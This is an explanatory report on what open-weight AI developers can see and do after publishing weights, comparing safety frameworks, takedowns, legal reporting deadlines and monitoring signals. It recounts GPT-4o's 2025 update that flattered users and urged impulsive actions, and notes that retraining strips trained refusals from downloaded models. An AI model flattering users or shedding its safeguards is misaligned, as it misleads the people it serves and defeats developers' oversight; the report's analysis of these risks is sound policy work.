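# What open-weight AI developers promise and do after release: monitoring, takedowns and response

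## What a developer loses and keeps when it publishes model weights

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta, Google, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published such models, and people use them for research, commercial products and private work on their own machines. Once a model is published, its developer no longer controls the copies and cannot switch them off if someone uses them for fraud or harassment. Some developers still promise, in published policies known as safety frameworks, to keep watch after release and respond to misuse. How much those promises can achieve depends on what a developer can still see and do once the files are public.

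### Weights, hubs and derivatives

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine what it produces from a given input. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight language models of 2025, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*. Anyone who has the weights, standard software and a large enough computer can run the model.

Companies can give people access to a model without sharing its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the options on a scale. Some models are used only inside the company. Others are available to the public through a chat application or an API (a channel by which other software sends requests to the model), and a few companies let customers train a model further on the company's own servers. Models offered to the public in these ways are hosted,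 meaning that people can reach them only through servers that the developer or another company controls. Further along the scale are models whose weights can be downloaded. "Open-weight" is a looser label than "open source", since most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta did with its Llama models. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to an OpenAI help page, anyone may modify and redistribute them, including commercially, subject to a usage policy. The licence therefore generally allows a stranger to upload a changed copy.

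Most people download weights from a model hub, a site or registry that stores models, such as Hugging Face, ModelScope, Civitai or Ollama's registry. Some hubs, including Hugging Face, also run models for visitors on the hub's own servers.

After release, people modify the weights, and each modified version is called a derivative. A fine-tuned model is one that has been trained further. Meditron, for instance, is a Llama model that its makers trained further for medicine. An adapter, often called a LoRA, is a small add-on file that changes what a base model produces when a user loads the two together. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. A quantised copy stores the weights in compressed form so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A safeguard-stripped model, which uploaders often label "uncensored" or "abliterated", is one whose maker deliberately removed the refusals that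 the developer had trained into it. A derivative can also be made from other derivatives. One person may merge two fine-tuned models, and a redistributor (an account that repackages other people's models) may then compress the merge and upload it under a new name.

Developers rely on two sorts of safeguard, and anyone who holds the weights can remove both. They can easily disable filters that sit outside the model and screen requests or answers, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Refusals trained into the model are harder to remove, but enough further training will undo them in any model, and thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. Removal is also quick and cheap, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.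 Users can trick hosted models into harmful answers too, but the providers can notice and respond.

### Two OpenAI models

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

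OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reversed a model update within days. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company places ahead of a conversation, to soften the behaviour quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

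Testing before release had not caught the fault. Automated evaluations looked good, a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI launched the model even though a few expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI was able to limit the damage because it ran the servers and could change the model for everyone who used ChatGPT.

Casper and colleagues compare this episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025. When they wrote, Hugging Face was recording over three million downloads of the model a month, and OpenAI could not reverse the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published the same day as the weights, warns that determined attackers could retrain the models to get past refusals or optimise them directly for harm, and that OpenAI could not then add mitigations or revoke access. OpenAI also does not offer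 gpt-oss through its own API, so it has no requests there to monitor for misuse.

The comparison fairly shows what OpenAI could do in each case, but it does not show how much harm the difference in control causes, because Casper and colleagues report no fault in gpt-oss-120b that called for a rollback. Their account of the GPT-4o case differs slightly from OpenAI's. They credit outside evaluation with finding the problem, while OpenAI credits usage signals and user feedback.

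Because OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss-120b once its weights were published, it did more testing before release. It retrained the model as an attacker might, to make it as dangerous as it could in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) writes that a developer that has published a model's weights can no longer update safety filters, revoke access, monitor patterns of use or shut the system down. Zhang also repeats a list, from earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, of five properties that distinguish downloadable models. Three of them (wider access, easier customisation and the ability to run the model locally) are the usual reasons for publishing. The other two are the inability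 to rescind access and the inability to monitor or moderate use. All five arise because the weights are on somebody else's computer, so a developer cannot easily keep the first three and avoid the other two.

Zhang's claim that none of the old interventions survive past that point is right about downloaded copies, but it overstates what the developer loses overall. A company that also runs its open-weight model in its own product, as Meta has done with its Meta AI assistant, keeps all its controls over that product. A developer can also stop offering its official copy for download, or publish a safer replacement, though Bengio and colleagues note that it cannot make people switch. It can release optional tools for people who build on its models, such as the two open-weight models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, which check content against a written policy. It also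 decides what to release next. Beyond its own product and its next release, the developer has to rely on persuasion or on other organisations.

### Who can act after release

The most complete account of those other organisations comes from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang wrote *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* after a workshop that the Partnership and GitHub held in April 2024. They trace a model from the firms that supply chips and data, through the developer, to hubs, modifiers, application builders and users, and they warn that many of these steps run in parallel or repeat. After release, the means of reducing risk are divided roughly as follows.

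| Who | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Public discussion of its model; reports that people send in | Remove its own copy; change the licence; publish a fixed version or safety tools; change the next release |
| Modifier | Its own changes and the feedback on them | Preserve, strengthen or strip safeguards; remove its derivative |
| Model hub | Uploads, uploaders' accounts and abuse reports, but not use on a downloader's machine | Remove a model or make it harder to find; warn or suspend uploaders |
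| Company running the model for others | Use of the model on its servers | Monitor, filter, refuse service |
| Application builder | Interactions inside its own product | Add filters, ban users, swap the model for another |
| Authorities | What investigations and reports bring them | Investigate; change the rules that bind everyone else |

A single company can occupy several rows. For example, a hub that also runs models sees a great deal about the people who use them there but almost nothing about those who download the same files. Its enforcement also depends on user accounts, so it works better against people who upload models than against people who download them.

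With open weights, the work of preventing misuse is divided among many parties. To limit non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual pictures of real people made or shared without their agreement, the developer can screen such material out of the training data, and both developers and modifiers can add filters. Hubs can moderate models tailored to produce it, application builders can add detection and a way for users to report it, and social media companies can limit its spread. Srikumar and colleagues observe that with so many parties, each with its own incentives and partial knowledge, some responsibilities can go unmet. A hosted model avoids some of this because one company often does most of these jobs, but outsiders can see less and control is more centralized.

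The workshop's results are also relevant to what a developer can sensibly promise. The full online text of Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* describes fifteen measures and names the parties best placed to carry out each. Ten measures fall under prevention, two under detection and three under response. Developers and application builders share the lead on monitoring, while developers and hubs share the lead on deciding when to retire a model. Hubs and application builders lead on enforcing consequences against people who break the rules, and developers are not listed for that measure.

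### Monitoring, takedown, withdrawal, correction and recall

Writers on the subject use several words for action after release as if they were interchangeable. They describe different acts by different parties.

Post-release monitoring means gathering evidence of how people use a model and its derivatives, which by itself changes nothing. A takedown is the removal of a model or derivative by the site that hosts it, either on request or on the site's own initiative. Withdrawal is the developer's removal of its own official copy. A correction is a repaired version of the model, or a repair that users can apply, and it helps only those who install it. Recall would mean retrieving or disabling the copies that other people hold.

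If a developer finds that its model gives dangerous medical advice and deletes the model from its own page on a hub, that is a withdrawal. If the hub deletes a compressed copy that someone else uploaded, that is a takedown. Posting version 1.1 to fix the problem is a correction. A clinic that already downloaded version 1.0 and runs it on its own computer will still have that version unless there is a recall.

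Article 3 of the EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes a recall from a withdrawal. A recall is any measure that aims to get an AI system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. A withdrawal aims to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. This definition of withdrawal is broader than one that covers only the developer's own copy.

Other texts use these terms less carefully. Partnership on AI recommends policies "to recall a model" but then describes criteria for ending hosting or changing the licence, which is mostly withdrawal in the terms above. It adds that a developer effectively cannot decommission the systems that others have built on its weights. "Correction" also has a second meaning. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) uses it for a range of restrictions on hosted models, including blocking particular users,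 capping the number of requests, disabling features, banning certain uses and shutting the model down. The paper excludes openly released models from its proposal because these restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for them.

### The argument for post-release commitments

O'Brien and colleagues based their plan for hosted models on incident response in cybersecurity. A company prepares, monitors, acts, and then reviews what happened to improve its preparations. The argument that similar commitments make an open-weight release safer depends on four premises, which developers seldom state.

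1. The developer learns of misuse in time. A report that arrives after the harm has run its course, or never leaves the victim's police file, does not count.
2. The developer can link the misuse to its own model. Someone has to establish that a harmful picture, program or chatbot came from this model or from a derivative of it, perhaps several modifications away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing harmful models to their origin among its priorities.
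3. Some action then reduces the harm. The developer need not be the one to act: a hub, an application builder or the police may do it on the developer's information. But the harm has to end up smaller than it would otherwise have been, which is a stricter test than the disappearance of a web page.
4. The lesson changes later releases. The developer trains the next model differently, tests it for the problem, opens access in stages or decides against publishing the weights.

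From these it follows that a release with the commitment is safer than the same release without it.

A developer must hear of misuse to respond to it or learn from it. If it identifies the model involved but finds nothing useful to do about the copies in circulation, it can still change its next model. This matters more for open-weight releases because the old copies remain in circulation.

OpenAI could satisfy all four in the GPT-4o case with its own staff and machines. It saw the problem in its usage data and user feedback. Tracing the problem was easy because the update had gone out on OpenAI's own service days before. OpenAI restored the earlier version and then began adding tests for flattery to its launch process. With gpt-oss-120b, much of the evidence of misuse would be on machines that OpenAI does not run, and OpenAI would need a hub's agreement to remove a stranger's copy from it.

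## What developers' safety frameworks promise for the time after release

Outsiders would expect to learn from a developer's safety framework what the developer will do if people misuse a model it has already published. The number of published frameworks grew quickly after Meta and other companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least twelve companies with a framework by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled over the year.

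These frameworks mostly cover the time before release: which dangerous abilities the developer tests for, what test result is too high, and who approves the launch. An open-weight developer cannot reverse a release as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so the few sentences about what happens afterwards matter more.

### Commitments, descriptions and research aims

Those sentences bind a company to very different degrees. In a commitment, the company states who will do what, on what trigger and by when, so that outsiders can later check whether it happened. In an invented example, a developer promises that its safety team will assess any credible report of an attack involving its model within five working days, alert the main hubs, and publish an account within a month. A description of current practice is weaker, because the company can change the practice without breaking a promise. A research aim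 is something the company hopes to learn how to do, so stating one comes close to admitting that it cannot do it yet.

Companies often mix all of these on one page. Five questions help to separate them: what the developer monitors, what triggers action, what action follows, how soon it follows, and what the developer publishes. Outsiders can check little if monitoring doesn't trigger any action or if a promise to act has no deadline.

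### Meta's framework in 2025 and 2026

Meta is a good test case because it has published model weights for years and has rewritten its framework once. It issued the first version, the *Frontier AI Framework*, on 3 February 2025 (Meta, 2025). The second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is dated 7 April 2026.

The first version of Meta's framework had very little on the time after release. It listed "response protocols" and staged release as example safeguards but did not explain them. Meta wrote that it needed to observe models in use and follow changes in the field, and that it would update the framework in response, but it set no date. The framework had no clause on incidents or on revising a risk assessment after publication. The most direct statement was at the end, in a list of research areas, where Meta said it would keep working on "more advanced methods for performing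 post-release monitoring of open source AI models".

The "Incident Response" clause in Version 2 describes Meta's practice. Meta states that it maintains a "comprehensive global incident response program", which identifies incidents from internal and external sources and reports critical ones "as appropriate". Meta does not define a critical incident, name the body that would receive the report, set a deadline, or describe any response beyond identifying and reporting incidents.

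External sources (victims, researchers, journalists and model hubs) matter most for a downloadable model. The clause could work well for downloaded weights if these people knew where to send reports and what Meta would do with them. But the only reporting channel that version 2 describes in any detail is for Meta employees, who can report breaches of the framework confidentially and with protection from retaliation.

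The closest thing to a real commitment is Meta's promise to update its preparedness report, which it publishes with each frontier release and which sets out risk ratings, test results and safeguards. Meta says it will update the report "promptly" when a change in circumstances materially alters its earlier assessment, for example when the model is involved in a "major incident" or when a release gives users more ways of using the model, such as a move from closed deployment to open weights. Outsiders can tell who will act, what will trigger an update and what will be published, but not how soon, since "promptly" could mean a week or a quarter.

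This clause can work for downloaded weights, because Meta controls the report no matter who holds the model. But a revised report can only warn users, such as a hospital or a software company, that the model is more dangerous than Meta first thought, and only after somebody has linked the incident to the model. If a copy of a Meta model with its safeguards removed were re-uploaded under another name and used for fraud, Meta could argue either way about whether "the model" was involved. Version 2's passage on modified models covers when Meta must write a new report and does not mention derivatives made by people outside Meta.

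Under the example about open release, Meta cannot reuse a hosted model's risk assessment unchanged when it decides to publish the weights. Its testers must assume that an attacker can train the model further, and they must train it in the dangerous fields themselves to estimate how capable it could become. This is probably the most valuable clause in version 2 for open weights, and it applies around the time of release, while Meta can still choose whether to publish the weights.

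Meta also promises to keep checking its safeguards after deployment. In the cybersecurity section, it says it will monitor for malicious use and for breaches of its safeguards "across our products", which covers Meta's apps and services but not a model running on someone else's computer. In the chemical and biological section, it says it will continue to monitor how well its safeguards work "following deployment". Meta's definition of deployment includes publishing weights, but Meta adds that not every requirement applies to every type of deployment.

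Meta can keep part of that second promise for open weights. It can run each newly published attack on its own copy of the model and record whether the refusals still hold. It can do this without seeing what users do, but it would not learn how many people had removed the refusals. Its monitoring of hosted models goes further. In a post about Muse Spark, its hosted flagship, Meta reports that automated systems monitor live traffic for unexpected problems.

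Under Version 2, Meta will revise its framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is inadequate or that the company has not followed it. The 2025 version had no such interval. Meta can revise the framework yearly however it releases its models, but it says it relies on observing models in use, and may see little of how downloaded copies are used.

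Meta's illustrative standard for a model that poses more than moderate chemical or biological risk is at least 80% safe responses on BioTIER, a test of refusals, and at least 40% against a typical set of attacks. The clauses on what happens after release are less precise, and the only number in them is the twelve-month interval.

Meta has also changed its response to a "high" risk rating. In 2025 the label in its table was "Do not release", and Meta would not release the model until it had brought the risk down. The label is now "Deploy with mitigations", and Meta may deploy the model once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The practical difference may be small for a hosted model, but an open-weight model's safeguards would have to survive retraining, and enough retraining removes trained refusals. If Meta applies its own assumption about attackers strictly,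 a model rated high should rarely qualify for open release based on its refusals.

Meta also changed its research list, which no longer includes the monitoring of open source models as a separate goal. Meta now says it will work on "more advanced methods for performing post-deployment monitoring of models". It may have widened the aim to cover everything it deploys, or its attention may have moved to hosted models, since it had published no new weights for a year. Meta's change log does not mention the edit, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

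### Muse Glimmer and the definition of frontier AI

Meta released its first open-weight model under version 2, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), it was Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4, sixteen months earlier, and its first under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model has about 30 billion parameters and, when compressed, runs on a good laptop. Meta did not offer it through its own API at release.

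The framework does not cover Muse Glimmer. Meta states in the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, that the model does not meet the company's definition of "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, the hosted model from which Meta distilled it.

Under version 2 a model can meet that definition in any of three ways:

- It is reasonably likely to be more capable, in at least one catastrophic risk area, than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models.
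- It is reasonably likely to match or exceed a model that Meta has already judged able to contribute substantially to a catastrophe if left without safeguards.
- Meta trained it with at least 10^26 computing operations.

Meta's stated reason concerns capability in general, while the definition depends on particular risk areas. The card partly fills that gap, because Meta assessed the model anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas. It tested chemical and biological risk directly. On VCT, a virology test, Muse Glimmer scored 37.0%, against 43.5% for Google's similarly sized Gemma 4 31B and 48.0% for Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Meta inferred the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control from those of Muse Spark. The card gives no figure for training compute, but by the usual estimate of six operations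 per parameter for each token of text, a model of this size would need roughly 550 trillion tokens to reach the compute limit. Any model small enough to run on a laptop is therefore unlikely to reach it.

The exclusion has large effects on the clauses about what happens after release. Version 2 requires preparedness reports only for frontier releases, so there is no Muse Glimmer report for Meta to revise after a major incident. If criminals used the model in a serious attack, the framework would not oblige Meta to change the model card. The promise to keep checking chemical and biological safeguards is also written for frontier models. It is less clear whether the incident response programme covers Muse Glimmer. Meta introduces the framework as a description of how it handles frontier AI specifically, but if the programme is company-wide, Meta would presumably not reject a report because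 the model was too weak. The yearly revision is unaffected because it concerns the framework itself. The model card directs feedback, comments and bug reports to Meta's Hugging Face page.

There is a reasonable case for drawing the line this way. If stronger models are already free to download, one more weak model adds little to the risk of catastrophe. Meta found Muse Glimmer roughly in line with other models of its size and below larger ones. If a company had to run a full process for every small model, it might also publish fewer.

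But harm after release depends on a model's reach as well as its capability. The page for a single compressed edition of Muse Glimmer showed 136,783 downloads in a month. Much of the documented misuse is also not catastrophic. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Meta leaves harms of that kind to safety processes outside the framework. Little in version 2 applies to someone harmed in an ordinary way by a derivative of a small open model.

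### Two texts written for open weights

Meta's framework covers hosted and downloadable models together, but two more recent documents focus on open-weight models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote one of them, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026), on behalf of Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. They took an existing framework for frontier models, identified the measures that fail once a developer loses control of the model, and proposed substitutes.

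It sorts models into three zones. A green model's remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after strangers have removed its safeguards. Its developer may publish the weights in full, and should then monitor the effects "via available feedback channels". The developer of a yellow model should restrict or stage its release, for instance by giving access to vetted researchers or offering an API while deciding whether to publish the weights. The document cites Z.ai's own staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example. The developer of a red model suspends or postpones its release.

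Tse and colleagues also consider a case that Meta does not discuss, in which a developer comes to see a published model as red. They say mitigation "must shift to ecosystem-level responses" because nobody can reverse the release. They acknowledge the limits but leave most of the practical questions open, including what evidence would lead to the reclassification, who would announce it, and which organisation would do what in the first week. Elsewhere they rely on the hubs and the companies deploying the model to check users' identities and monitor use.

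The document is more definite about when to test a model again. It says developers should repeat the affected tests after a material change in the training data, training methods, architecture, the model's ability to use tools, or the mode of release. These are all changes the developer makes. The list doesn't include reports of serious misuse, which is a surprising gap in a document about open weights. The document does recommend shared systems for early warning and incident response, and it recommends that developers watch publicly hosted derivatives and learn from abuse of comparable hosted models.

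They also match the effort to the model's capability. A model more capable than the best closed models calls for continuous monitoring after release, while one well below the frontier needs only lighter measures such as community self-governance. Like Meta's definition, this approach is weak when a modest model spreads widely, although even a green release gets some monitoring.

The document recommends measures that developers "should" take, which makes it a useful standard for judging Z.ai. Z.ai staff helped write it, but the company does not commit in it to applying any of the measures to a particular GLM model.

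Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, set out its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026, shortly after publishing the weights of its Inkling models. The company wants to do much of the monitoring before the weights are public. Access could begin with a limited group using an API, widen to the general public under monitoring, and reach open weights last. In between, customers could train the model further on the company's own servers, where it can still watch usage, maintain safeguards and revoke access. Monitored public access is meant to show what kinds of misuse might appear "once controls come off" and to help others prepare.

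This staged approach makes good use of the period when the developer can still observe some use of the model, and the company stresses that the stages need not end in open weights. But the evidence is biased, because people who know the company is watching have reason to behave, and those with the worst intentions can wait until the weights are available to download. A developer would learn more about careless misuse and failed attempts than about what a determined group does in private.

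Thinking Machines says in its statement that each release should inform the next, but it does not promise to monitor downloaded copies of Inkling, handle reports about them or publish anything on misuse. It calls the statement a high-level framework and "not a complete release standard". It says a fuller version, with criteria for access and conditions for stopping, will follow as it learns from Inkling and later models, but it gives no date.

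### NVIDIA, Amazon and the developers with no listed framework

NVIDIA's approach comes from product engineering. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and "observability", with higher scores for hazards that are harder to notice. A highly probable hazard of maximum severity that strikes in random places scores 40 if it is easy to detect and 64 if it stays hidden. By this method, publishing weights should itself raise the score for many kinds of misuse, because the developer can no longer see them.

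NVIDIA's teams review risk assessments periodically and repeat them when certain thresholds are met, for instance when a hazard occurs "with high severity or frequency". Tse and colleagues include no such trigger based on real-world events. If the new assessment raises the model's risk category, NVIDIA requires stricter internal approval before it releases the latest version, so only that version benefits.

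Simkin and colleagues also state that NVIDIA is not developing any frontier models, which they define as models that exceed the most advanced in existence. Less than a year later, the company released Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters that NVIDIA (2026) calls "frontier-scale". The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a model can be very large without being the most capable. But this definition will exclude nearly every open-weight release, because the best open models trail the best closed ones.

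Amazon became a more important case on 1 December 2026, when it published the weights of a model called Ergo. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* relies mainly on capability thresholds, which the company checks in evaluations before deployment. Amazon says it will update the framework as models and safety science develop. In a questionnaire for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Amazon answered "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. That answer describes a practice but does not specify which reports Amazon would act on or what it would do about a model that people had already downloaded.

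Four other major open-weight developers, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, have no framework among the twelve published ones listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and compares such policies. Its list still gives Meta's framework under the old name, so it predates April 2026, and the four developers may have published frameworks since. Mistral's model card for Medium 3.5, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, places "primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls" on the organisations that deploy the model.

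When a company says nothing about this, outsiders have no statement to compare with its conduct, though it may still act against misuse. These are not minor developers. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, for example, is slightly smaller than Muse Glimmer and scores slightly higher on the Artificial Analysis index.

The table sets the answers side by side. A dash marks a developer for which there is no framework text to compare.

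| Developer and date | What it monitors | What triggers action | What action follows | By when | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, February 2025 | Models in use and changes in the field | Its own observations | Updates the framework | No date | Framework, model cards, research papers |
| Meta, April 2026 | Incidents; how well safeguards work; malicious cyber use in its products | A "major incident"; a move to open release; doubts about the framework | Revises the preparedness report or the framework; reports critical incidents "as appropriate" | "Promptly" for reports; at least every 12 months for the framework | Preparedness reports for frontier models; framework with change log |
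| Z.ai and Concordia AI, November 2026 (recommendations) | Feedback channels, hosted derivatives, abuse of comparable hosted models | Reclassification of a published model as red | "Ecosystem-level responses" | No date | Model cards, technical reports and evaluation data, at release |
| Thinking Machines, July 2026 | Use of hosted versions before the weights are public | Evidence gathered at each stage | Widens or holds access; informs the next release | No date | A fuller framework, still to come |
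| NVIDIA, August 2025 | Known hazards, partly from incident databases | A severe or frequent hazard; a significant change to the product | Repeats the risk assessment; may tighten approval of the next version | Periodic review | Risk data in model cards |
| Amazon | Incident reports, as one source on risks | A capability threshold reached in testing | Safeguards | Before deployment | Framework and an evaluation of its Nova Premier model |
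| Mistral | – | – | Leaves primary responsibility for safety controls to deployers | – | Model card |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | – | – | – | – | No framework on METR's list |

The deadlines column has the fewest entries. When developers name an action, it is usually revising a document or changing a later model. None of the clauses described here commits a developer to asking a hub to remove a dangerous derivative, withdrawing its own copy, or warning people who have already downloaded the weights.

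### Legal duties and the case for vagueness

Legal rules set more exact deadlines. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign up must monitor their models after release and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. Tse and colleagues note that these duties extend to openly licensed models that pose systemic risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of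 death or serious injury. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, nearly the same threshold that Meta set in version 2, so small open models are again likely to be exempt. Both sets of rules count the time from when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that never learns of one cannot miss a deadline. The EU code reduces that problem by requiring companies to look for incidents.

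Developers have a serious reason to stay vague: the technical methods for reducing risk from open-weight models are, as Bengio and colleagues put it, immature. Meta lists post-deployment monitoring as a subject for research, which concedes that it has not solved the problem, and Tse and colleagues cite Meta's framework as evidence that developers acknowledge the gap. A company that promised to detect misuse on other people's computers within five days would be promising something it cannot do. Detailed rules might also entrench poor methods while better ones are still in development.

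Critics who compare AI companies with those in aviation or nuclear power reply that much of what is missing needs no new science. A developer can publish an address for reports of misuse, say how soon it will answer, name the person who decides what happens next, and state each year how many reports it received. It can limit each of these promises to misuse it learns about, so that no one expects it to act on misuse it cannot detect. METR (2025) has shown that such clauses can be written down. Its framework text, written as if by a developer, includes reporting of serious incidents on timelines set by severity and a reassessment of the framework at least once a year.

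The developers' argument is convincing for detection but much less so for response. Immature monitoring explains why Meta cannot promise to find every misused copy of a Llama model, but not why "promptly" has no time limit or "major incident" has no definition. Developers may also keep their promises vague to avoid most of the legal risk that specific ones would create under SB 53, which allows California to fine large developers that fail to follow their own published frameworks.

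## What a developer can and cannot see of its model's use

Meta has promised to revise a preparedness report after a major incident, but it can only do so if it hears about the incident. The reporting deadlines in the EU and California also depend on the developer learning of an incident. A downloaded model sends its developer no data about how it is used, so the developer has to rely on traces of use that people leave elsewhere.

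Monitoring is immature even for hosted systems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the practice for NIST, the US standards agency, in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They held three workshops in spring 2025, with more than 250 participants, and reviewed 87 papers. Participants complained that they had no agreed methods, no clear place to send incident reports and little reason to share what they knew. These complaints show what practitioners think, but NIST did not measure how well anyone's monitoring works.

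NIST's document has little on open weights. It covers monitoring of an AI system and the components around it, but not how models spread, which is much of what an open-weight developer would want to know. One participant said that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", and the papers that Rao and colleagues cite broadly support this view.

A developer can look for misuse in nine places, and other people hold most of the evidence.

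| Signal | What it measures | What it misses | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Requests for certain files on a hub | Who downloaded, why, and copies from elsewhere | The hub, which publishes totals |
| Access forms | Details people give before downloading | False details; people who get a copy from someone else | The developer |
| Hub pages and example outputs | What uploaders say about a derivative, and samples of its work | False labels; models shared privately | The hub, mostly in public |
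| Code that names the model | Projects that load the model by name | Private code; renamed copies | Code-sharing sites; security firms that study malware |
| Traffic on the developer's hosted version | Requests, answers and accounts | Every downloaded copy | The developer |
| Scans for exposed servers | Machines that answer strangers, and the models on them | Closed machines; what people ask the models | Whoever runs the scan |
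| Other companies' threat reports | Abuse that the company detected | Abuse it missed or kept private | AI and security companies |
| User reports | Problems that somebody noticed and sent in | Victims who don't know which model was involved | The developer |
| Journalism and court cases | Cases that somebody investigated | Most cases, and the early stages of nearly all | Reporters, police and courts |

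### Download counts and access forms

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts a download whenever a program requests one of the files it has chosen for that kind of model, by default a settings file such as config.json. It also counts requests that only check the file's details without fetching it. A company whose automated test checks the file every night therefore adds about thirty downloads a month, while an engineer who downloads the model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds one.

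The count can also miss downloads. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* said that users might be fetching only the weight files, which the hub was not counting for those models. For compressed models in the GGUF format, the count can instead be too high. Hugging Face counts every GGUF file, so someone who copies a page with a dozen compressed versions registers a dozen downloads. The monthly total for Muse Glimmer's compressed edition is therefore a rough guide to interest in the model, since the downloads could come from far fewer people.

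A developer can pay for more detail. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, organisations on its paid team and enterprise plans can see daily totals for each model, though these still count the same user repeatedly. As an extra on the Enterprise Plus plan, the hub will export a log showing the time, country, region or city, and software used for each request. The hub replaces the user's identity or internet address with a code that the developer cannot reverse. OpenAI could learn from such a log that one account had downloaded gpt-oss on forty days, but not whose account it was or what the person did with the model.

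Many developers use access forms, which require people to give contact details and agree to a usage policy before they can download a model. These forms let developers identify some of the people who download their models. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study of the law on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, points out that a form can record who obtains a model but cannot enforce any limit on what they do with it.

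A developer might try to use the form to turn away dangerous people. In an invented example, one million people submit the form, and 100 of them intend serious harm. The developer's check catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, which would be impressive for a check based on a name, an email address and a stated purpose. It flags 90 dangerous people and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless applicants, so fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 people flagged intend serious harm.

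If staff spent fifteen minutes on each name, they would need about 2,500 hours. If the developer refused everyone on the list, it would turn away nearly 10,000 legitimate users. Ten malicious people would still get the weights, and any of them could post a copy for the other 90.

A second check with the same error rates would cut the list to about 181 people, 81 of them malicious, but only if it used evidence unrelated to the first. To get that evidence, the developer would have to ask for identity documents or call an employer, and applicants who disliked that could look for a copy elsewhere. Screening is more practical during a staged release. With 500 applicants for early access, the same check would wrongly flag about five, and the people the developer refused would not yet have a public copy to download.

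### Hub pages and public code

Hub pages give more information about what a derivative model is for than download counts do. A derivative's page often names the parent model and describes the derivative's purpose, and on image hubs users post samples of what it makes. Researchers have used this material to find models built for abuse. One study cited by Mai and colleagues identified 35,000 variants on public hubs that could generate non-consensual images of individuals. A developer can find such pages without special access if it assigns someone to look.

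The uploader writes most of this information, though, and can easily falsify it. Mai and colleagues add that the signals disappear when models move to file-sharing sites, private forums or messaging channels. If an uploader doesn't name the parent model, someone has to infer it from the weights or outputs, which is much harder than reading a page.

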